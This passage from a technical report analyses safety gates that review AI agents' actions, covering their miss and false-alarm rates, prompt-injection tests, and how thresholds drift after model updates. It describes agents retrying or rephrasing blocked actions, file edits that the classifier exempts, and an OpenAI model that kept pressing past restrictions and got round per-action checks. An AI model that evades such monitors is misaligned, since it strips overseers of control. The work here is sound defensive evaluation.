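- After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Cutting that to three interruptions is a reduction by a factor of 240, which OpenAI rounds to about 200. OpenAI says the proportions depend on the work and on how the customer has set up the sandbox.

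OpenAI's two approval rates describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 99.1% applies to requests that users had approved, while the "effective" rate of 99.93% covers all actions, including those that stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review's false-alarm rate could be about 0.9% or 0.07%, depending on the denominator, and auto mode's 0.4% lies between them. Readers can't tell from these figures which gate interrupts harmless work more often, because auto mode's classifier also examines shell commands that Codex would run in the sandbox without review.

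OpenAI tested safety mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the cases in which the agent overreached by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Its miss rate of 9.7% is lower than the 17% Anthropic measured for auto mode on real actions, but higher than the 5.7% Anthropic measured on synthetic leaks, which are the closer comparison. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

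OpenAI's test of prompt injection, in which hidden text tries to redirect the agent, shows how much the choice of cases affects the result. The reviewer denied 99.3% of cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The same reviewer denied 90.2% when OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and tampering with data. Part of this drop probably comes from invented cases that were less serious than intended.

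A third figure, 96.1%, comes from a set of difficult runs and counts a run as caught if the reviewer would deny at least one action in it. This standard is easier to meet than denying the right action, because a run with several harmful actions gives the reviewer several chances, and a false alarm on a harmless step also counts as a success.

Auto-review reads more than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, but seldom does. This gives it a better chance of finding out who owns a file or job, but also exposes it to anything an attacker has planted in the tool results. Anthropic's experiment suggests that more text can make a checker perform worse, but that result came from one model and 52 actions,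 so it may not hold for OpenAI's reviewer.

When a user disagrees with a denial, they can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial. OpenAI monitors these overrides as an easy way to find possible false alarms.

OpenAI acknowledges limits to its figures. Its red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found cases in which the reviewer approved commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

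### An independent stress test of auto mode

The most critical published test of auto mode comes from outside Anthropic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on tasks much like those of the infrastructure agent: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. They wrote 128 requests that varied in how vague they were, how many targets they covered and whether they concerned production systems. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for a particular ticket, but other jobs on the list have very similar names.

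A fixed rule determined which targets each request covered. An action on anything else counted as harmful. The researchers ran the requests in isolated containers with simulated tools, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and then had Claude Opus compare each action with the rule. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Harmful actions | Of these, allowed | Harmless actions | Of these, blocked |
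|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits exempt from the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Ji and colleagues calculated an interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for the overall miss rate of 81%. They resampled whole requests, because actions that follow from the same request are related. The whole interval is well above Anthropic's 17%, so chance alone can't explain the gap.

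Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never checked. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project, and auto mode exempts edits to such files. The agent was not trying to avoid the check, but when it removed the wrong entry from one of these files, the edit counted as a missed harmful action. The exemption makes sense in ordinary programming, where a developer can undo such an edit. It makes less sense when a project file controls live systems, as it often does in infrastructure work.

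But the exemption explains only a small part of the difference, since the classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it examined. It blocked the other 29.7%, along with 31.9% of the harmless actions, so it separated the two no better than chance. A stricter or looser setting would not have helped. The researchers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the classifier can't read the tool results that might show who owns which job. Somebody had noticed Anthropic's 52 actions in ordinary sessions, so many of them were probably more obvious.

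The two tests also define harm differently. Under the fixed rule, cancelling the wrong job in a development queue is as harmful as cancelling one in production. Auto mode was stricter in the high-impact settings, where it missed 74.7% of harmful actions, compared with 88.1% in the low-impact ones. Its false alarm rate was also higher there, at 34.8% compared with 9.2%. A lower threshold would also reduce misses and increase false alarms.

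One of the four tasks strongly affects the overall miss rate. Clearing out stored files produced 84 of the 142 harmful actions, and the gate missed 78 of those. Without that task, it would have missed 37 of 58, or 64%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the agent often retried a blocked restart one service at a time, and each refusal counted as another false alarm.

Errors in the labels probably don't change the conclusion. A person checked 50 actions and disagreed with Claude Opus's labels on six. Ji and colleagues report that reversing those six labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. That understates the uncertainty, because the same error rate across the full set would mean about 30 wrong labels. Even if all 30 were harmless actions that Opus had wrongly counted as missed harm, the miss rate would still be 76%.

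The paper's account of how the miss rate varies with the number of targets is less well supported. The gate missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named a single target (interval 83.3% to 100%) and 77.6% when it covered the widest range (65.6% to 88.9%). These intervals overlap, although the researchers say they do not. They do acknowledge that the mix of tasks explains part of the trend.

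Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with no gate. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks out of 128. They ran each request only once, so this difference is too small to show that the gate helped.

The researchers present their result as a measurement on a different workload and do not claim that it contradicts Anthropic's. That seems right, because the 17% comes from mistakes that people noticed in everyday coding, while the 81% comes from requests designed to be ambiguous. The infrastructure company couldn't use either figure for its own agent, whose tickets probably include both everyday and ambiguous requests. It would have to run the gate on its own labelled actions, including the file edits that the classifier skips. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure,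 and in August it still advised users to review important changes to production systems themselves.

### How the companies set strictness

Neither gate gives users a numerical threshold to adjust. The documentation for auto mode, also from Anthropic, describes rules written as ordinary sentences, in four levels:

1. Hard prohibitions block an action whatever the user wants.
2. Ordinary block rules stop other risky actions.
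3. Exceptions override the ordinary block rules.
4. A user's explicit request for the exact action overrides any ordinary block rule that remains.

Anthropic's customers can loosen the gate by adding exceptions or tighten it by adding block rules. They can also list the code repositories, storage and internal services they trust, which prevents many false alarms without weakening the rules for other destinations. OpenAI's customers can replace part of the reviewer's written policy. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox so that common safe actions no longer need review, instead of telling the reviewer to be more lenient.

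Adding one block rule to auto mode can make the gate much looser, because a custom list of block rules replaces the built-in list unless the customer includes a marker that keeps the defaults. For example, a customer who adds a rule about databases and forgets the marker would remove the built-in rules, including those on production deployments and on overwriting shared code history.

Anthropic provides a command that asks a model to criticise custom rules and point out any that are ambiguous or likely to cause false alarms. The model's feedback is useful, but it doesn't give the customer an error rate, and the rates Anthropic measured no longer apply once the customer changes the rules.

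Neither company describes a formal statistical procedure for choosing the wording. Neither reports a maximum miss rate set in advance, confidence intervals or a correction for the number of wordings tried. Anthropic compared the 17% miss rate with the alternatives and concluded that its gate was a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. OpenAI said its results made it confident enough to use Auto-review internally.

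A formal test would have needed more data than Anthropic had. To show with 95% confidence that a gate misses fewer than 10% of such actions, Anthropic could have allowed at most one miss among 52. Even the strict first stage missed more than three on average. With nine misses, the company could conclude only that the rate is below about 28%. It had enough harmless actions to calculate a threshold for false alarms, but it would still have had to decide on weak evidence how much harm to accept.

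### Comparing the two gates

Each company chose its own test cases, so its results may favour the kinds of harm it considered when designing the gate. In one test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks against both companies' products. It tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

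This is better evidence about the models than about the gates. When Trajectory Labs turned off Claude Code's permission checks, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. If that average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

The test is more informative about Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access. The combination of sandbox and reviewer therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test, which measured how often the reviewer denied a harmful request. Trajectory Labs instead measured whether the whole attack succeeded, including any steps the reviewer never saw. Trajectory Labs also built its own browser connection for the scenarios, without the safeguards in either company's browser tools. By the time Anthropic published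 the results, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledged might have performed differently.

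## What a model update does to a threshold

Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate of Claude Code's gate with a model that is no longer its usual checker. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review with GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort, and say that stronger models are better at spotting risk and working out what the user wants. An update may therefore improve a gate, but the old threshold's error rates apply to the old agent and checker, and they can change even if both new models are better.

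### Five changes an update can bring

Let $P(x)$ be the share of the agent's actions that are of kind $x$, $h(x)$ the share of those that are harmful, and $s(x)$ the score the checker gives them. With a threshold of $t$, the allowed-harm rate is

$$\sum_{x:\,s(x)<t} P(x)\,h(x)$$

A new agent can change $P$ and $h$, and a new checker changes $s$.

**The agent proposes different actions.** Suppose the infrastructure company's new agent combines steps that the old agent ran separately into one long shell command. The commands are just as safe, but the classifier gives long commands high scores, and the old log contains few of them. The false-alarm, miss and allowed-harm rates can all move in either direction. No guarantee from the calibration set still holds, because the new actions are not exchangeable with the labelled ones. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and Rahman and Tabassum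 (2026) list it alongside label shift and concept shift in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes the same problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. A detector calibrated on curated harmless prompts may have a very different false-alarm rate on real users' prompts.

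New tools can sharply raise a detector's false-alarm rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read a finished run and flag it if an attacker's planted text redirected the agent. They fixed each threshold on training data, then hid the names of all the tools the detectors had been trained on. The false-alarm rate of a logistic regression rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and that of a small neural network from 4.5% to 73.7%. Neither detector's training data had included unknown tools, and both happened to treat them as a sign of attack. When the researchers also hid some tool names during training, the network's false-alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. This precaution doesn't cover every change. A detector that reads the full text of each step caught about 80% of attacks on the kinds of tasks it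 was trained on, but only 34.5% of attacks on banking tasks when its training data included no banking tasks.

**The same kind of action becomes harmful more or less often.** The old agent may have checked that a storage volume was unused before deleting it, while the new one deletes it straight away. If the classifier reads only the command, it gives both deletions the same score. Suppose that, among the 1,400 actions scored between 0.3 and 0.5, the number of harmful ones doubles from 15 to 30. The gate still flags 600 actions, and its false-alarm rate stays at 2.8%. But it now misses 34 harmful actions instead of 19, so the miss rate rises from 35% to 49% and the allowed-harm rate from 0.095% to 0.17%. The guarantees on missed and allowed harm no longer hold, and any threshold set by the cost rule is no longer valid, because a score in this range used to mean about a 1% chance of harm and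 now means about 2%. This is called concept shift, and it is hard to notice because the distribution of scores stays the same.

**The base rate moves.** In pure label shift, the proportion of actions that are harmful changes, but the distribution of scores within each class, harmful and harmless, stays the same. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate therefore don't change, and guarantees on them still hold. The allowed-harm rate changes in proportion to the base rate. Large changes are plausible, since 11 of the 20 misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between two releases. A limit on the miss rate is therefore more likely to hold for a new agent than a limit on allowed harm. It may fail, though, if the new agent has learned to avoid the obvious mistakes and makes only the subtle ones.

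**A new checking model scores the same action differently.** The agent's actions and the base rate stay the same, but both error rates can move, and no guarantee carries over. The old labels are still correct, so the company can at least run the old actions through the new checker. Abbasi and colleagues provide a good example with AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. They ran the same prompt, with the same rule for raising an alarm, on two checking models and two collections of recorded runs:

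| Recorded runs | Checking model | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% |
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% |

Switching the checker from Llama to Claude cut false alarms by more than three quarters on AgentDojo but raised them by two fifths on AgentDrift. A Llama 3.3 model generated the AgentDrift runs, so the Llama checker may have produced fewer false alarms there because the style resembled its own output. Even so, a company that tested the Claude checker only on AgentDojo would have greatly underestimated false alarms on work like AgentDrift's.

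**The agent adapts to being blocked.** $P$ then depends on the threshold itself, because the agent reacts to each refusal. An agent that gives up after one refusal gets a harmful action past the infrastructure gate 35% of the time, while one that makes up to three independent attempts succeeds 73% of the time. Both agents have the same miss rate per action, so a guarantee on that rate can hold even though far more runs end in harm. If the new agent also learns to rephrase what the gate refused, the miss rate per action rises too.

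A real update usually brings several of these changes together.

### A worked shift with bell-shaped scores

Suppose the company has a better classifier, whose scores for harmless actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for harmful actions follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless actions and 75% of the harmful ones.

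After an update, harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation and harmful scores fall by the same amount. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the new rates at the old threshold are

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 1-\Phi(2.33-0.5) = 3.4\%$$

$$\text{recall} = 1-\Phi(2.33-2.5) = 57\%$$

Across 20,000 actions, 55 of them harmful, false alarms would rise from about 200 to 680 and missed harmful actions from 14 to 24. The allowed-harm rate would rise from 0.07% to 0.12%, so a gate that had met a limit of 0.1% would no longer meet it.

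AUC, a common summary of a classifier's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It would fall only from 0.98 to 0.92, which many people would still consider very good. If harmful scores had also risen by half a standard deviation, AUC wouldn't have changed, but the false-alarm rate would still have risen to 3.4%, and recall to 88%.

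Strict thresholds are affected most, because they lie far out in the tail of the score distribution, where a small shift changes the share of scores above the threshold by a large factor. The same rise in harmless scores would multiply a false-alarm rate of 5% by 2.5 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8.

### Shifts in real model releases

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far scores move between real releases. They studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They trained each probe on one version of a model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the same prompts through the next version. Because the prompts didn't change, any change in the error rates came from the scores. In 18 tests on 16 updates, the false-alarm rate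 at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. Four of the tests show the range:

| Update | False-alarm rate, as a multiple of the old one | Recall before | Recall after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
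| Tulu-3, last training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first Mistral update, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The later Mistral update is more dangerous because the probe's recall halved, and the only outward sign would have been fewer alarms, which a company could easily mistake for an improvement.

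Recall rose in all ten tests where false alarms at least doubled, so in those tests the old threshold had become too strict for the new scores. The bell-curve approximation also fits reasonably well. In about 57 of 63 comparisons from the second half of the study, the change in the average and spread of harmless scores accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5. The change in the average alone did so in 46.

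The ten doublings in false alarms probably overstate the danger for a company whose gate is already in use. Nine of them came from updates that started with a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, and nearly all of those updates turned it into a chat model. Among the eight updates from one chat model to another, false alarms doubled in one and recall collapsed in one. Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format and the data between the two halves of their study, so they don't attribute the difference to the type of update. The results apply most directly to gates that use a probe to read a model's activations. A checker that answers in words has no probe, but its answers can also shift.

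Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in an earlier paper, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, after adding artificial noise to the numerical representations that a toxicity classifier reads. AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, while the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%. They describe the noise as turning each representation by about one degree, but their definition of random noise implies that it has that strength in each of 896 dimensions, which would make the turn closer to 30 degrees. In Shire and Kim's 18 tests, real updates changed AUC by at most 0.0058, so the simulated collapse is probably a poor guide to ordinary updates.

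The loss is larger when a company moves a monitor from one model to a different one. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which recall at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 99.5% to 61.6%, and calibration raised it only to 76.0%. Such a drop means the monitor had become worse at separating harmful from harmless cases, which a new threshold can't fix.

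### How far an error rate can move

A company can put a limit on the damage without knowing which kind of change has occurred, as long as it knows how different the new behaviour is. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. An error by the gate on the next action is one such event, so at a fixed threshold

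$$\text{new error rate} \le \text{old error rate} + d_{TV}$$

If the old false-alarm rate was 1% and the distance between the old and new scores of harmless actions is 0.05, the new rate can be at most 6%. The distance would be 0.05 if the new agent replaced 5% of the harmless actions with a kind the old agent never took. The rate would reach 6% only if the gate stopped all the new actions and had stopped none of the ones they replaced.

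In the bell-curve example, a shift of half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.197. This puts the limit on the false-alarm rate at about 21%, six times the actual rate of 3.4%. The limit on the miss rate is 45%, and the actual rate is 43%. The limit is nearly exact for misses because the threshold lies close to the point where the old and new curves of harmful scores cross. It is much too high for false alarms because the threshold is far out in the tail.

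*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) extends the idea to conformal methods. It bounds the loss in a conformal guarantee by a weighted sum of total-variation distances, so a company can reduce the loss by giving less weight to old cases that differ from current ones. This requires suitable old cases. In the tests reported in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), reweighting often failed to restore the promised coverage. Opoku and Banahene, who use a different distance in their limit for whole runs, say that after a drift no method can certify the same risk without an assumption connecting the old data to the new.

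The larger problem is measuring the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this impractical without knowing the probability densities of both distributions. The infrastructure company would find it hard even after sorting its actions into 100 equally common kinds, because two samples of 20,000 actions each from the same agent would typically appear about 0.04 apart by chance.

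This makes the limit almost useless for rare harm. If the allowed-harm rate was 0.1%, a distance of 0.05 permits a rate of up to 5.1%, far more than all the harm the present agent proposes. To be sure the rate is at most 0.2%, the company would have to show that the distance is no more than 0.001. The inequality mainly shows that a guarantee of 0.1% no longer holds after even a small unexplained change in behaviour.

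### Fixed cuts and percentile cuts

A fixed cut stops every action above a certain score, whereas a percentile cut, like those Meta uses for code changes, stops a certain share of actions. A percentile cut may seem to solve the problem of updates, because it moves with the scores. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 2.33 flags about 240 actions in four weeks, or the riskiest 1.2%. The table compares keeping that threshold with keeping that percentage:

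| Change after the update | Fixed cut: alarms | Fixed cut: harmful actions missed | Percentile cut: alarms | Percentile cut: harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 14 | 240 | 14 |
| All scores rise by half a standard deviation | 720 | 7 | 240 | 14 |
| Harmless scores rise and harmful scores fall | 710 | 24 | 240 | 34 |
| Ten times as many harmful actions, same scores | 610 | 138 | 240 | 322 |

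The percentile cut works perfectly when all scores move together, as they roughly did in many of Shire and Kim's tests, but it does much worse than the fixed cut when the agent becomes more dangerous. If harmful actions increase tenfold, the fixed cut still misses a quarter of them, and the engineers can tell from the jump in alarms that something is wrong. The percentile cut misses 59% and raises the same 240 alarms as in every other month.

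Shire and Kim tried several methods for carrying a threshold across an update, including one that kept the share of unlabelled traffic above the threshold constant. This method missed a larger share of harmful prompts when they became more common, because the share of traffic that could raise an alarm stayed fixed. When harmful prompts rose from 1% of traffic before the update to 5% after it, recall fell from around 40% to between 20% and 23% in seven tests, and from about 70% to 32% in the other two. Abbasi and colleagues tried something similar on new kinds of work, resetting each threshold on 200 unlabelled runs to reproduce the old alarm rate. This reduced the logistic regression's false alarms, but the neural network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, compared with 68% on familiar work.

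A percentile cut is therefore suitable when the company is mainly worried about the engineers' workload and has other evidence that the agent hasn't become more dangerous. The company usually lacks that evidence after a new release, so a fixed cut, with a plan for handling a sudden rise in alarms, seems safer.

### One gate on several agents

Few published studies hold a gate fixed and change only the agent behind it. The closest, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026), tests a classifier that reads an email agent's replies. The classifier compares each reply with the records the agent retrieved and flags heavy overlap, which may mean that a planted instruction is copying itself from one agent to the next. At the same threshold of 0.5, it flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies by gpt-6-luna (36.5%) and 98 of 192 by gpt-6.1-sol (51.0%).

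Sol set off more false alarms because it followed instructions better. Half the tasks asked the agent to quote a record or reuse a template in full. Sol did this correctly in 93 of 96 cases and Luna in 30 of 96, and the classifier flagged all of these correct replies. A more capable agent can make a gate look worse without doing anything harmful.

Xiao then set a separate threshold for each model so that none of that model's 192 calibration replies raised an alarm. On new replies written to different request templates, the false-alarm rates were 7.8% for Luna and 35.9% for Sol. The calibration replies came from only 24 templates, so they were worth far fewer than 192 independent cases. Even so, a rate of 35.9% would be very surprising after zero alarms from 24 templates if the new templates were similar. But Xiao had also changed the format of the records, so the two sets weren't exchangeable.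 Under the stricter standard on false alarms, the classifier also caught only one of Luna's 19 harmful replies, down from 11. Sol produced no harmful replies, so its miss rate is unknown.

The classifier is crude and the tasks favour copying, so a gate that understands the user's request should do better. Other studies also report differences between models, but what they test is less like a gate on actions. *RAIL Guard* (2026) applied one scorer with a threshold of 7.0 to text written by four models. The share of outputs that failed ranged from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 17.0% for GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2's figure leaves out some subjects. On code alone, 46.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's outputs failed, compared with 14.0% of Gemini's. These rates count every output that failed, whether or not the scorer was right, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality.

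*Agent or Human?* (2026) addresses a related problem, detecting code changes written by AI agents. With a threshold tuned on other agents' work, its detector found 0.5% of the changes made by Claude Code, which it had not seen in training. An arbitrary threshold of 0.5 would have found 12.3%. Tuning on known agents therefore gave a worse result than an arbitrary choice, although the detector was weak on Claude Code at any threshold.

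Developers' own comparisons often focus on how frequently their models misbehave. Anthropic reports that certain incidents in which Claude Opus 5 was trying to complete the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate comparable to that of its Mythos 5 model. OpenAI ran the same monitor on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it flagged less than half as many of Astra's runs as of Sol's. Neither comparison gives the share of misbehaviour the monitor missed for each model. If Astra's harmful actions were harder to recognise, the monitor would also have flagged fewer of them.

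### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. When the company gave some employees access to it, the model misbehaved in ways that none of the existing pre-deployment tests had revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and it sometimes got round checks that judged one action at a time. A threshold calibrated on the earlier models' actions would have been based on almost no examples of this persistence.

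OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that the ones they missed were all low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention by the time of publication several weeks later.

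The replay is reassuring about the failures OpenAI already knew of, but provides little basis for a threshold. OpenAI doesn't give the number of situations or the miss rate. The replay also can't show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work, because OpenAI chose only situations that had gone wrong. Even in those situations, the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, since its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction was imperfect.

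Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious. It has since been tuning them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". Loosening the threshold alone can't achieve that, and OpenAI has published no error rates from before or after the tuning.

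## Detecting when a threshold no longer holds and setting it again

OpenAI dealt with its long-running model by pausing access, writing new tests, replaying known failures and then restoring limited access. A company whose gate has a calculated threshold can follow much the same order after an update, but it also has to measure the error rates again. The infrastructure company could do this in six steps:

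1. Record which versions of the agent and the checker the threshold belongs to.
2. When either is about to change, replay logged work through the new version.
3. Run the new version in shadow on current work and compare its scores with the old ones.
4. Label a fresh sample of actions.
5. Recalculate the threshold from that sample.
6. Release the new version to a small share of the work, with a way back to the old one.

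### Noticing the update

A company may not know that its model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address customers use to reach it. It proposes an automatic check that blocks an update until somebody has reviewed it. This only works if the provider keeps the old version available. Otherwise the customer has to notice the change quickly, and *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends tracking fingerprints of outside models and tools to do so. An agent's behaviour can also change because its data has changed. In an example from the second paper, a faulty data pipeline fills a legal agent's database with outdated case law, and the agent starts citing superseded rulings.

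*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for banks, contains the strictest published rule. When a provider releases a new version of the model behind an agent, the bank suspends the agent, discards the old baseline, recalculates the alarm threshold on new runs and reinstates the agent only if it passes. The riskiest agents get no exemption, and the bank checks for new versions every hour. At 700 actions a day, the infrastructure agent would take about 29 actions between checks.

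Storing the versions with every action closes that gap, as long as the provider reports them truthfully. It also works for gates like Claude Code's, which can switch to another checker when the usual one is unavailable. The gate can then look up the threshold for the pair in use and send actions to a person if it finds none.

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three tiers by risk. Changes to models and guardrails are in the highest tier. They go through automated tests, then need approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. Minor changes to a prompt's wording are in the lowest tier and need only the automated tests. A company shouldn't put wording changes to a checker's instructions in the lowest tier, because that wording may be the threshold.

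*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows that changing a prompt can push risk above the limit a threshold was set to meet. The researchers calibrated a threshold for when a language model should answer a question, limiting risk to 10%, and then changed the prompt. The risk was 7.8% with a more formal wording, but 20.3% with a prompt that asked for reasoning. Recalibrating on the reasoning prompt reduced the risk to 6.7%, and the researchers say that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to do this. That would not be enough for the infrastructure company, which needs about 3,000 actions without a miss to show that allowed harm is below 0.1%.

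### Comparing the old version with the new

If only the checker has changed, the company can score its 20,000 labelled actions again and have new error rates the same day.

On current work, which nobody has labelled yet, the company can start by counting how often the two versions disagree. *RADE* (2026) defines this as

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

where $g$ is the outcome a version chooses for request $x$, such as answering, escalating or authorising an action. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be correcting old mistakes. The measure also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. *RADE* therefore uses it to find the requests that need inspection, and recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one.

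To compare two checkers for a gate, the company only needs to label the actions on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 590 of the next 20,000 actions, or about 3%. The new checker flags 530 actions that the old one allowed, four of them harmful, and allows 60 that the old one flagged, 14 of them harmful. It therefore misses ten more harmful actions than the old one and raises 480 more false alarms. Labelling the 590 actions takes just under ten hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole log. However, this method measures only the difference between the checkers, so the company won't find harmful actions that both miss.

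When the agent changes, the company needs new labels. It can give the new agent the recorded contexts and collect its next action in each, but the old labels help only where the new agent proposes an action already labelled in that context.

### False alarms show sooner than misses

The earlier bell-curve example had a false-alarm rate that rose from 1% to 3.4% and a miss rate that rose from 25% to 43%. The second change does more damage but takes far longer to notice:

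| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate | 1% to 3.4% | 25% to 43% |
| Cases needed to see it | 1,000 harmless actions | 50 harmful actions |
| Actions the agent must take | About 1,000 | About 18,000 |
| Time at 700 actions a day | A day and a half | Just over three and a half weeks |

Among 1,000 harmless actions, the old gate would raise about ten false alarms and the new one about 34. A gate whose false alarm rate was still 1% would raise 20 or more in only about one in 300 such samples, so the change would be easy to detect. The engineers need no extra labels, because they already deal with every flagged action.

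Among 50 harmful actions, the old gate would miss about 12 or 13 and the new one 21 or 22. If the company treats 19 or more misses as a warning, it has an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 3% chance of a false warning. But only 0.275% of actions are harmful, so collecting 50 takes about 18,000 actions. Someone also has to label nearly all the actions that the gate allowed to find the harmful ones it missed.

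Counting the harmful actions the gate catches doesn't solve the problem. Over four weeks that number would fall from about 41 to 31, but chance alone or a safer agent could produce the same drop.

A staged release slows the evidence further. If the new agent handles 5% of the work, it takes 35 actions a day. At that rate, the rise in false alarms takes a month to show, and the rise in misses takes about 17 months. The small share limits the damage in the meantime, but a few weeks at 5% without a visible problem are no evidence that the miss rate has held. AWS recommends rolling back automatically when quality falls below a set level, and testing the rollback every quarter. For a gate, such a trigger works well for false alarms but responds much too late to misses.

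If a provider replaces the checker without notice, the company can detect a rise in misses faster by running a fixed set of known harmful actions through the checker every day. With its 55 real cases, the company would see 14 misses one day and perhaps 24 the next. The daily test can't detect new kinds of harm by the agent.

### Reweighting old cases

Harmful actions are rare, so a company will want to reuse its old labels after an update. Several statistical methods allow this under certain conditions, but researchers have tested most of them on other kinds of data, such as stock prices, aircraft parts and exam questions. Among the methods below, only separate thresholds by group and a form of reweighting have published tests on tool-using agents.

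Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each old case a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ under the new agent}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ under the old agent}}$$

Suppose long combined commands made up 1% of the old agent's actions and make up 20% of the new one's. Each old example of such a command gets a weight of 20, and every other action gets 0.81. The company then calculates the threshold from the weighted scores.

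If the ratio is unknown, the company can estimate it without labels. It mixes old and new actions, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and uses $p/(1-p)$ as the weight, where $p$ is the estimated probability that an action is new.

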